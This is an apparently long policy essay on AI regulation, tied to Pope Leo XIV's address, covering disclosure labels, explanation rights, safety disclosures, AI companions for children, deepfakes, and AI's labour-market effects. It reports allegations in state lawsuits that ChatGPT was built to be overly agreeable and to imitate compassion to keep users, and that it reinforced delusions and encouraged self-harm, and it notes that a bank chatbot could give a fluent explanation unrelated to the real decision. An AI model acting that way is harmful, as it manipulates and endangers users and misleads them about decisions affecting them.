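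Labels on those ads might not have helped voters. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence even people who recognise an ad as AI-made, which matches the chatbot experiments. Research on social media labels is a little more encouraging. A review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels about how a post was made from labels warning that it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI origin barely changed whether people intended to engage with a post, and the warnings did more to discourage sharing.

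Labels also change how people judge the content around them. In an experiment that *Unspectacular Feed* describes, labelling AI-generated images made participants less likely to believe the claims they illustrated, whether true or false, and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. This resembles the implied truth effect, in which people give more credit to items without a warning when other items carry one. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

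Barely a quarter of known AI campaign ads carry a disclaimer, so a voter who has learned to look for one could easily take the rest for real footage. Labelling only some ads might therefore be worse than labelling none, although nobody appears to have tested this on campaign ads. A legislator who wants labels should at least want them on nearly everything the rule covers. Where the content is false, the legislator should prefer wording such as "this event did not happen" to "made with AI".

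### The cost of being honest

Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to achieve that coverage, because people who admit to using AI are trusted less. For *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants. They asked people to judge professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed it. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms that disclosed AI in their advertisements and 20% for graphic designers.

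Gentler wording did not remove the penalty, even when the person said AI had only proofread the work or a human had checked it. Participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still penalised disclosure, but less. The penalty remained whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI.

A fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful. If a professor's software grades essays badly, students should trust the grades less, and the experiments don't establish how much trust each person deserved. However, some evidence suggests that people overreact. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) summarises research in which readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true and whether or not AI had written them. Readers apparently assumed that nobody had supervised the AI. News labels might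 therefore work better if they included who checked the article.

The trust penalty is more an argument for a legal duty to disclose than against one. Under a voluntary scheme, an honest firm loses customers to a competitor that keeps quiet. A compulsory scheme exposes both to the same loss of trust, but only if the authorities can catch the quiet firm. Given the finding about exposure, a company that expects to be caught would do better to disclose first. The EU's requirement for machine-readable marks could therefore be useful even if ordinary readers never look at them. A regulator or journalist could check a suspicious video for a mark, provided that the mark survives editing and the tool's maker complied.

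Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will last. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, they write that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and reliable. A legislature would therefore be wise to review the wording of its labels every few years.

### Explaining decisions and rankings

The nurse most needs to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects her. It also forbids such decisions, with some exceptions. Where it permits them for a contract, she can contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

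In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling largely removed a defense banks could previously use, that the agency only calculated a score and a human employee made the decision.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the agency behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The nurse's bank, for instance, might tell her that it would have approved the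 loan if she had been in her job for two years instead of eight months.

That kind of explanation is called a counterfactual, and it partly answers the objection that explanations would expose trade secrets. The bank can tell the nurse what would have changed her result without publishing the model. If it still claims that an answer would reveal a secret, the Austrian judgment requires it to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs her right against the bank's. The information may still be kept secret, but the bank no longer decides that alone. Lenders also worry that applicants will game a model they understand. Some will, but some of the ways to raise a credit score, such as paying off debts, are things the lender wants applicants to do.

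Unreliable explanations are a harder problem. A modern scoring model may combine hundreds of factors in ways that its engineers can't summarise. Engineers often explain a single result by fitting a simpler model to the complex one's behaviour in similar cases, but two methods can give different main reasons for the same refusal. And if the nurse asked the bank's chatbot why she had been refused, its language model could write a fluent, sympathetic answer that had nothing to do with the scoring model.

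The best reply is to require explanations that someone can test. An auditor with access to the model can change the length of the nurse's employment, run her application again and see whether the decision changes. A legislature could go further and require the bank to lend to her if she returned with the two years' employment and nothing else had changed. It could also require lenders to use simpler models when they cannot explain the complicated ones. These might be less accurate, by an amount that depends on the data, but lenders have used fairly simple scorecards for decades. American law has long required creditors to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

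The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, for people affected by high-risk systems. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is outside those sections. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so the nurse would have trouble relying on Article 86 before December 2027. For now the GDPR is the safer basis for her complaint.

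Rankings, which Leo warned about in the address, need a different rule because they affect people who never applied for anything. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content and any options users have for changing those criteria. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

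This is a very general explanation. The same law entitles an author to reasons when a platform demotes a post for breaking its rules, but not to an individual explanation when the algorithm merely ranks the post low. A job seeker whose profile a networking site shows to recruiters on the ninth page of results gets no individual explanation either. Platforms make billions of rankings a day and could not reasonably explain each one, but a law could give people a right to ask for an explanation when a ranking affects their livelihood.

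### Disclosing what a developer knows about safety

The last duty falls on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most of its requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The law protects employees who report certain dangers.

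EU law directs more of this information to officials and businesses. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must give documentation to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities and to companies that build products on the models. They must also publish a summary of the content used to train the models. These duties began in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of Article 50, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

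None of this would help the nurse directly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and a wrongly refused car loan doesn't meet that definition. A bank's scoring model is usually a specialised system that neither set of rules covers. The documentation could help her indirectly if the bank's chatbot or letter-writing software ran on a general-purpose model, because the software's supplier could learn about the model's known weaknesses before selling the product.

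Trade secrets are a more serious concern here than in lending. A detailed account of how a model failed a test of whether it would help with weapons could assist a rival or a terrorist. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, but it would be better if an authority regularly read the full versions, because otherwise the public has to trust the developer's judgement about what to leave out.

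The Californian penalty also looks small for companies of this size. One violation could cost a developer at the revenue threshold at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a larger developer would lose a smaller share. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

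## How could AI harm family relationships and children, and what can lawmakers do?

Leo XIV said in his August address that AI could reduce people and relationships to "data and simulations" and fill young minds with content that "distorts desire", but he didn't explain how. The words about simulations best fit AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The words about desire could cover pornography, sexual deepfakes and social media feeds that companies tune to hold attention.

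*Magnifica Humanitas* had listed measures for children, such as age limits, that mostly concern what happens online. In the address, Leo also spoke to what children might lose at home, saying that people first learn "trust before calculation, generosity before competition" in the family. On that view, a technology that replaced a child's time with family would do harm even if all its content were suitable for children.

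### How a chatbot becomes a companion

On Character.AI or Replika, a user picks or invents a character, and a language model writes the character's replies. The character is available at any hour, and its replies draw on earlier conversations and usually agree with the user. Suppose a lonely 15-year-old tells it about a quarrel with a friend. The reply is sympathetic and prompts him to say more. As he does, the replies become more personal because the model has more information about him. After a few months, he would have to start from the beginning to explain his troubles to anyone else.

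Ordinary assistants can end up in the same role. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of short conversations, where warmth is most appealing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour such as expressing emotions and claiming to have had personal experiences. The average score rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. A third of the British adults they surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

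"Data and simulations" describes this fairly well. A company stores what the boy confides and may use it to train its models. *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that a quarter of the teenagers who had used companions said they had shared personal information, such as their real name, location or secrets. The affection is a simulation because the character needs nothing from him. Michael Robb, head of research at the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, told Klein that real relationships involve disagreement and friction, whereas developers make companions "agreeable and validating".

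A simulated relationship can also be useful practice for real ones. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and identifies 53 topics, which include emotional support, exploring one's identity and rehearsing relationships, as well as attachment and dependence. People who post on Reddit about their chatbots aren't typical users, so the analysis can't show how common each of these is.

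### How many young people use them?

*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), by Common Sense Media, is the source of the most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. That probably overstates how many have artificial friends, because the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), that could include ChatGPT and Claude. Common Sense Media campaigns for a ban on companions for minors, but Robb himself told Klein that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

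Narrower questions produce much lower figures. The table compares that survey with the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | What the young people had ever done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
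| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| The same | The same | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |

The gap between 12% and 32% may reflect growth over six months, but "discussing feelings" is also a looser term than "emotional support". Either way, only a minority use chatbots for this, while 54% of teenagers in the Pew survey had used them for schoolwork. American adults are similar to teenagers, with 10% using chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

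Most children still prefer people, at least for some questions. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 73% said they would first ask an adult about their health or body, while 12% would first ask a chatbot. But among daily AI users, 27% chose the chatbot. A quarter of children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

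Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to one daily for a week and felt less lonely after every session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely than a control group. They had underestimated how much the conversations would help.

That relief doesn't seem to build up over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot with people who played word games. Over three weeks, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The conversations may have encouraged them to be sociable, or left them wanting something better.

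Kirk and colleagues tested whether people become more attached to an AI with a warm manner. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation every weekday with one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold to very warm. The researchers set the warmth by altering the model's internal calculations, so participants could not easily change it by asking. People with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But they grew less keen on the conversations, and the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session.

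Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. The researchers calculated that for every 23 people who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Most people did not show this pattern, but a product with a hundred million users could still cause it in many people.

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics they chose themselves. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (a regression coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness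 scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

Journalists and politicians mostly cite another result, that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample over the month, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

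Evidence on dedicated companion apps also leaves cause and effect unclear. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The associations were very small, and the second survey measured chatbot use, social life and well-being at the same time, so people whose friendships had collapsed during the year might have turned to Character.AI as a result. Among children, 54% of daily AI users in the 2026 Common Sense survey felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI rarely or never, but loneliness may have led some children to use AI more.

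The best causal evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended, although nearly a third of the participants had dropped out by then. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for money, so expectations may account for some of the effect.

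Very few of these people used AI as a friend. 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked AI. Leo's warning about simulated relationships may therefore be too narrow, because a useful chatbot can displace other people even if it doesn't simulate affection.

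We can learn little about children from these trials, because Kirk's participants were adults and the average age in Fang's was 40. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an American mother, Cynthia Montoya, remembers her daughter Juliana, who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. One case doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death. But a trial of a thousand people would almost certainly miss a harm that struck one child in 50,000, and such a harm would still justify a law. Legislators who want to restrict AI companions for minors should probably argue from such cases and from caution, because the average effects in adults are too small to support the argument alone.

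### Feeds and sexual deepfakes

A social media feed can change what a young person wants without anyone intending it. A girl of 14 pauses on a video about dieting. The ranking system records the pause, predicts that she will watch similar videos and shows her several. She watches some of them, partly because they are in front of her, and the system records this as confirmation of its prediction. Video makers see which videos spread and produce more like them. The system ends up increasing the interest it was measuring, which is a reasonable interpretation of "distorts desire".

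American juries have accepted some version of this argument. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta and Google in cases about minors' addiction to social media and awarded a combined $381 million, according to TNW (2026). Those verdicts decided what the companies owed in particular cases, and researchers still dispute how much social media feeds harm the average teenager.

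"Flooding" seems too strong a word for what children encounter in chatbots. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown them something unacceptable or not meant for their age, and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of those affected had told a trusted adult, so parents will tend to underestimate the problem.

The case against sexual deepfakes depends less on evidence about average effects, because each one wrongs an identifiable person. A boy can upload a classmate's holiday photo to an app that replaces her clothes with an invented naked body, then post the result in a group chat. This takes no technical skill, and it can happen to a girl who has never taken an intimate picture. Labelling the image "made with AI" does little for her, because her classmates may already know that it is fake. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys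 general urged technology companies to act against such images, which they said "overwhelmingly target women and girls", according to Law360's *2025's most notable state AG activity by the numbers*. Orrick's *State Attorneys General Update* (2026) reports that state attorneys general later pressed Elon Musk's company xAI for stronger safeguards against exploitative deepfakes.

### Limits on companions

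The strictest American proposal is New York's S 9051, which forbids companies to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The legislature gave the bill final approval in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), but it also needed the governor's approval. California's milder law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. The suicide procedure is probably more valuable than the reminders, since similar notices did little to change people's behaviour in experiments.

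States have moved first because Congress has not, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) explains. Several federal bills compete:

- The SAFE KIDS Act, which Republican John Curtis introduced in June 2026 with Democrat Adam Schiff, would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parents' powers (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).
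- A bill from Andy Kim, a Democrat, and Jon Husted, a Republican, would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romance with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).
- A Senate committee has advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, while the House has passed a package that several senators call "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

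A bill's effect depends heavily on how it defines an AI companion. McQue reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules to exempt some of their key products. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, where much of the emotional use happens, while one that covered every chatbot with a friendly tone could stop children from using AI maths tutors.

A legislature could avoid this by regulating how a chatbot behaves with minors, whatever the company calls the product. The Kim–Husted ban on romantic interactions works this way. A law could go further and require chatbots to be less warm by default with young users. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this wouldn't make them much less helpful, since participants found the cold versions about as helpful as the warm ones. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with children before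 lawmakers relied on it.

### Age checks and parental controls

To apply any rule for minors, a company has to know which users are minors. It can ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. It can estimate age from a face or writing style, but this is least reliable around the legal boundary, where a 17-year-old looks much like an 18-year-old. Asking for an identity document works better, but it means collecting sensitive information from adults too. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, which is a national test of some of these methods.

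Parental controls avoid part of the problem because a parent vouches for the child's age. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But parents can only use these controls if they know their child uses the product. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while about half of parents said their teenager did.

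### Deepfake offences

The law is more settled on AI-made intimate images. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has gone further by making it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it. Laws on child sexual abuse material in both countries already cover many AI-made images of minors.

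The offenders who use undressing apps are often schoolboys. A criminal record may be a heavy penalty for a 14-year-old who used an app for a few seconds, though his age does not lessen the harm to the victim. Legislators could send most young offenders to youth courts or supervised programmes and reserve the heaviest penalties for the companies that sell the apps. That would also be closer to Leo's request for accountable service providers.

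### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responds that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, and that it wants industry-wide rules. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

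The states are relying on consumer protection law, arguing that OpenAI misled customers about safety and failed to disclose known risks. This approach doesn't require a new chatbot statute, and it had already yielded $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The states want penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values, though this demand has little to do with children.

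OpenAI may find it harder to defend itself than social media companies once did. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. TNW reports that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a coalition of states was also investigating the company. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so the litigation looks partisan, but concern is broader. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general signed a letter asking companies to protect children who use chatbots and social media. A lawsuit can produce remedies faster than a divided Congress can, but it begins after someone has been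 hurt and binds only the company that loses.

### Privacy, free speech and young people's autonomy

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children, preferring transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

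Age checks raise a serious privacy objection, because blackmailers could exploit a database that links identity documents to intimate conversations. A law can reduce this danger by requiring a separate service to confirm only that someone is over 18, delete the document, and never learn which site requested the check. It can't remove the danger, because people still have to trust the service to obey. The strictest checks therefore make the most sense for sexual material and simulated romance, and the least for homework help.

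Free speech is a larger obstacle in the United States than in most countries. Minors have constitutional rights there too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. A ban on chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with minors therefore looks easier to defend than a ban on all chatbot companionship for them, which would also cover conversations about grief or football. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

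Young people also have interests that their parents may not share. A girl whose stepfather abuses her may ask a chatbot for help because she can't ask anyone at home, and a law that let parents read every conversation could put her in danger. A better rule would let parents limit time and features without reading the conversations, and would send warnings about abuse at home to a trained person outside the family. It would also take age into account. S 9051 treats a nine-year-old and a 17-year-old student alike, although the student may soon be living alone.

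### What support for parents would add

Leo asked legislators to "support parents in their educational mission". The Second Vatican Council called parents the "primary and principal educators" of their children, so in Catholic teaching, schools and governments assist parents rather than replace them. Most child-safety law regulates the relationship between a state and a company, but Leo's request gives parents their own claim to assistance.

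In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely, and the same share had heard nothing about it from school. Filters can block sexual images, but a parent or teacher has to explain to a boy why he shouldn't make one of a classmate. Public money for evening classes, plain guides and trained teachers would help them do that more than another settings menu would. It would also support Leo's wish that people learn when not to use AI.

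The request also counts against both extremes in the legal debate. A complete ban overrides parents who have good reasons to permit an AI companion, such as the mother of an autistic 16-year-old who uses one to rehearse conversations. Relying on parental controls alone can leave a mother who works nights responsible for supervising a product that its own engineers don't fully understand. Lawmakers can test any bill by asking what happens to a child whose parents do nothing. A law in Leo's spirit would give that child protective settings by default and block sexual role-play, while letting parents relax some of the other limits.

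If the findings of Zhao and colleagues apply to children, which nobody has tested, even a perfectly safe homework assistant could lead children to ask their parents for help less often. The measures above would not prevent this, because a regulator would find nothing wrong with the assistant's conversations. Schools could respond by setting some work that children have to do with someone at home, such as interviewing a grandparent, and legislators could give parents more free evenings to help with it.

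## How could AI make family life economically insecure?

The last of Leo XIV's three warnings about the family in his August address was that AI could erode it through "economic models that make family life economically precarious". He did not name any such model. The phrase could mean one company's way of doing business, such as an app that pays drivers per delivery, or a whole economy in which wages no longer support a household.

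AI could make a household economically insecure in at least four ways. Consider a hypothetical couple in Ohio, both aged 24. She has an accounting degree but can't find a first job, because firms now use software for the work they used to give juniors. He stocks supermarket shelves, and a program changes his shifts every week. When he asks for a raise, his manager knows that few other employers are hiring. The couple put off getting married.

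Leo described none of this in the address. His complaint there about workers and "the optimization of systems" is based on paragraph 150 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which discusses the pressure that machines put on workers. The shelf-stacker's situation is closest to this. Unemployment is a theme of the encyclical's chapter on work. The links to weaker bargaining and delayed marriage are mostly inferences by economists and sociologists, though Leo did ask for policies that let young people "look to the future with confidence".

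### The family wage

Leo XIII argued in *Rerum Novarum* (1891) that a worker's agreement does not by itself make a wage just. He wrote that a man who accepts bad terms for fear of something worse is "the victim of force and injustice", and that his pay must at least support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner". He turned to the family slightly later, hoping that a man who earned enough to keep a wife and children would save and buy property.

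In 1931 Pius XI wrote that a worker's wage should support his family as well as himself, but that employers should not have to pay wages that would ruin the business. In 1981 John Paul II wrote that family allowances or grants to mothers who stayed at home could meet the same need. He also used the term "indirect employer" for the governments and other institutions that shape what a direct employer can offer. The term plainly covers legislators, and it might also cover a company that sells scheduling software.

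In paragraph 4 of the encyclical, Leo XIV wrote that the Church could not simply repeat Leo XIII's teaching. His request for verifiable measures on jobs and retraining and his warning against idolizing profit suggest that a firm owes something to the staff it replaces with AI, and that making a profit does not meet that obligation, though he did not say how much the firm owes.

Catholic Stand's essay on the encyclical criticizes Leo for keeping to "the categories of 1891 and 1981" on work, which assume that people normally work for pay. That assumption holds for now, since American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. If AI removed most paid work, many families would have no employer to pay them a family wage. Catholics would then have to argue from the principle of the universal destination of goods that families have a claim on what the machines produce.

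### Lost first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations where AI could do more of the work fell by 16% relative to the others, after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

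The gap had grown to 19% by June 2026, from 15% a year earlier on the same measure, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022, while it grew by about 10% elsewhere, which left it 19% lower relative to other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half the gap therefore comes from growth in other jobs, some of which the Ohio accountant could presumably have taken.

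Employers seem to have made the change mainly by hiring fewer young people, and departures rose little. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and in those that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Both findings would be expected if AI were responsible, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it opened before AI was widely used, and the estimates are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

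Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They calculated the ratio of employment in exposed jobs to employment in other jobs, and compared how it had changed for young and older workers. In state and industry records, the young workers' ratio fell by about 16% relative to the older workers'. In a national household survey it fell by about 12%, but when they gave each combination of state, occupation and month equal weight, the fall shrank to 2% and was no longer distinguishable from chance.

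They also found relative falls of about 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. Employers tend to stop hiring juniors when they are nervous. In those recessions, exposed industries also shed older workers, whereas this time their employment of older workers appears to have risen slightly, although that estimate is imprecise.

Unemployment among recent graduates has not surged so far. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June to August 2026, when many of that year's graduates were looking for work. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This conflicts less with the payroll evidence than it seems to, because an accounting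 graduate who waits tables counts as employed but may earn too little to rent a family home.

Other 2026 data point to a slow squeeze on hiring:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs.
- Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The estimate's makers said that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the shortfall.
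- *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose data run to early 2026, found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the occupations where AI exposure had risen most. For those without a bachelor's degree the fall was about 15%.

The last figure may matter most for families, because Americans without degrees tend to have children earlier and with less savings. It also suggests that the public debate focuses too much on graduates.

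These studies make it likely that young people are finding it harder to enter some exposed occupations, and plausible that AI is one reason. They don't measure families. Most Americans aged 22 to 25 are neither married nor parents, so any effect on households would come later, through lower earnings. Earnings losses can last that long. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took about ten years to catch up, a period when many people would otherwise marry and have children.

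### Unpredictable hours

Scheduling software predicts how many customers a shop will have, using past sales, the weather and local events, and then assigns just enough staff to each part of the day. If the forecast changes, so do the shifts. The employer avoids paying idle staff, but a shelf-stacker may lose four hours' pay on a wet Tuesday or have to find a babysitter by noon. This is probably the clearest example of workers' dignity giving way to "the optimization of systems", because the software can harm him even when it works as intended.

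The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett surveyed nearly 28,000 hourly workers at large American retail and food companies for a 2019 article in the *American Sociological Review*. Unstable schedules were associated with more psychological distress, worse sleep and less happiness, much more strongly than low wages were. Insecure household finances accounted for part of the link, but conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for more. The survey alone can't prove that unstable schedules caused these problems, because workers who were already struggling might have ended up in the jobs with the least stable schedules.

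A later study by Harknett, Schneider and Véronique Irwin provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. After Seattle began requiring large retail and food employers to give two weeks' notice of shifts, workers there became happier, slept better and had less material hardship relative to similar workers in other cities. This supports Leo's worry about families better than any of the employment studies does. It is weak evidence about AI, though, because managers used scheduling software long before ChatGPT, and some still make disruptive schedules with spreadsheets.

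### Weaker bargaining power

AI could hold down wages without replacing anybody. A call-centre worker who knows that a chatbot could take her calls may not ask for a raise, and if other firms are hiring fewer people, she can't easily threaten to leave. Leo XIII's point about agreements made out of fear would apply to her even though she kept her job.

Economists often look for such a change in the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) used a different measure for the same quarter. The first figure covers businesses outside farming and treats part of self-employed people's income as pay, while the second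 covers the whole economy and counts only employees.

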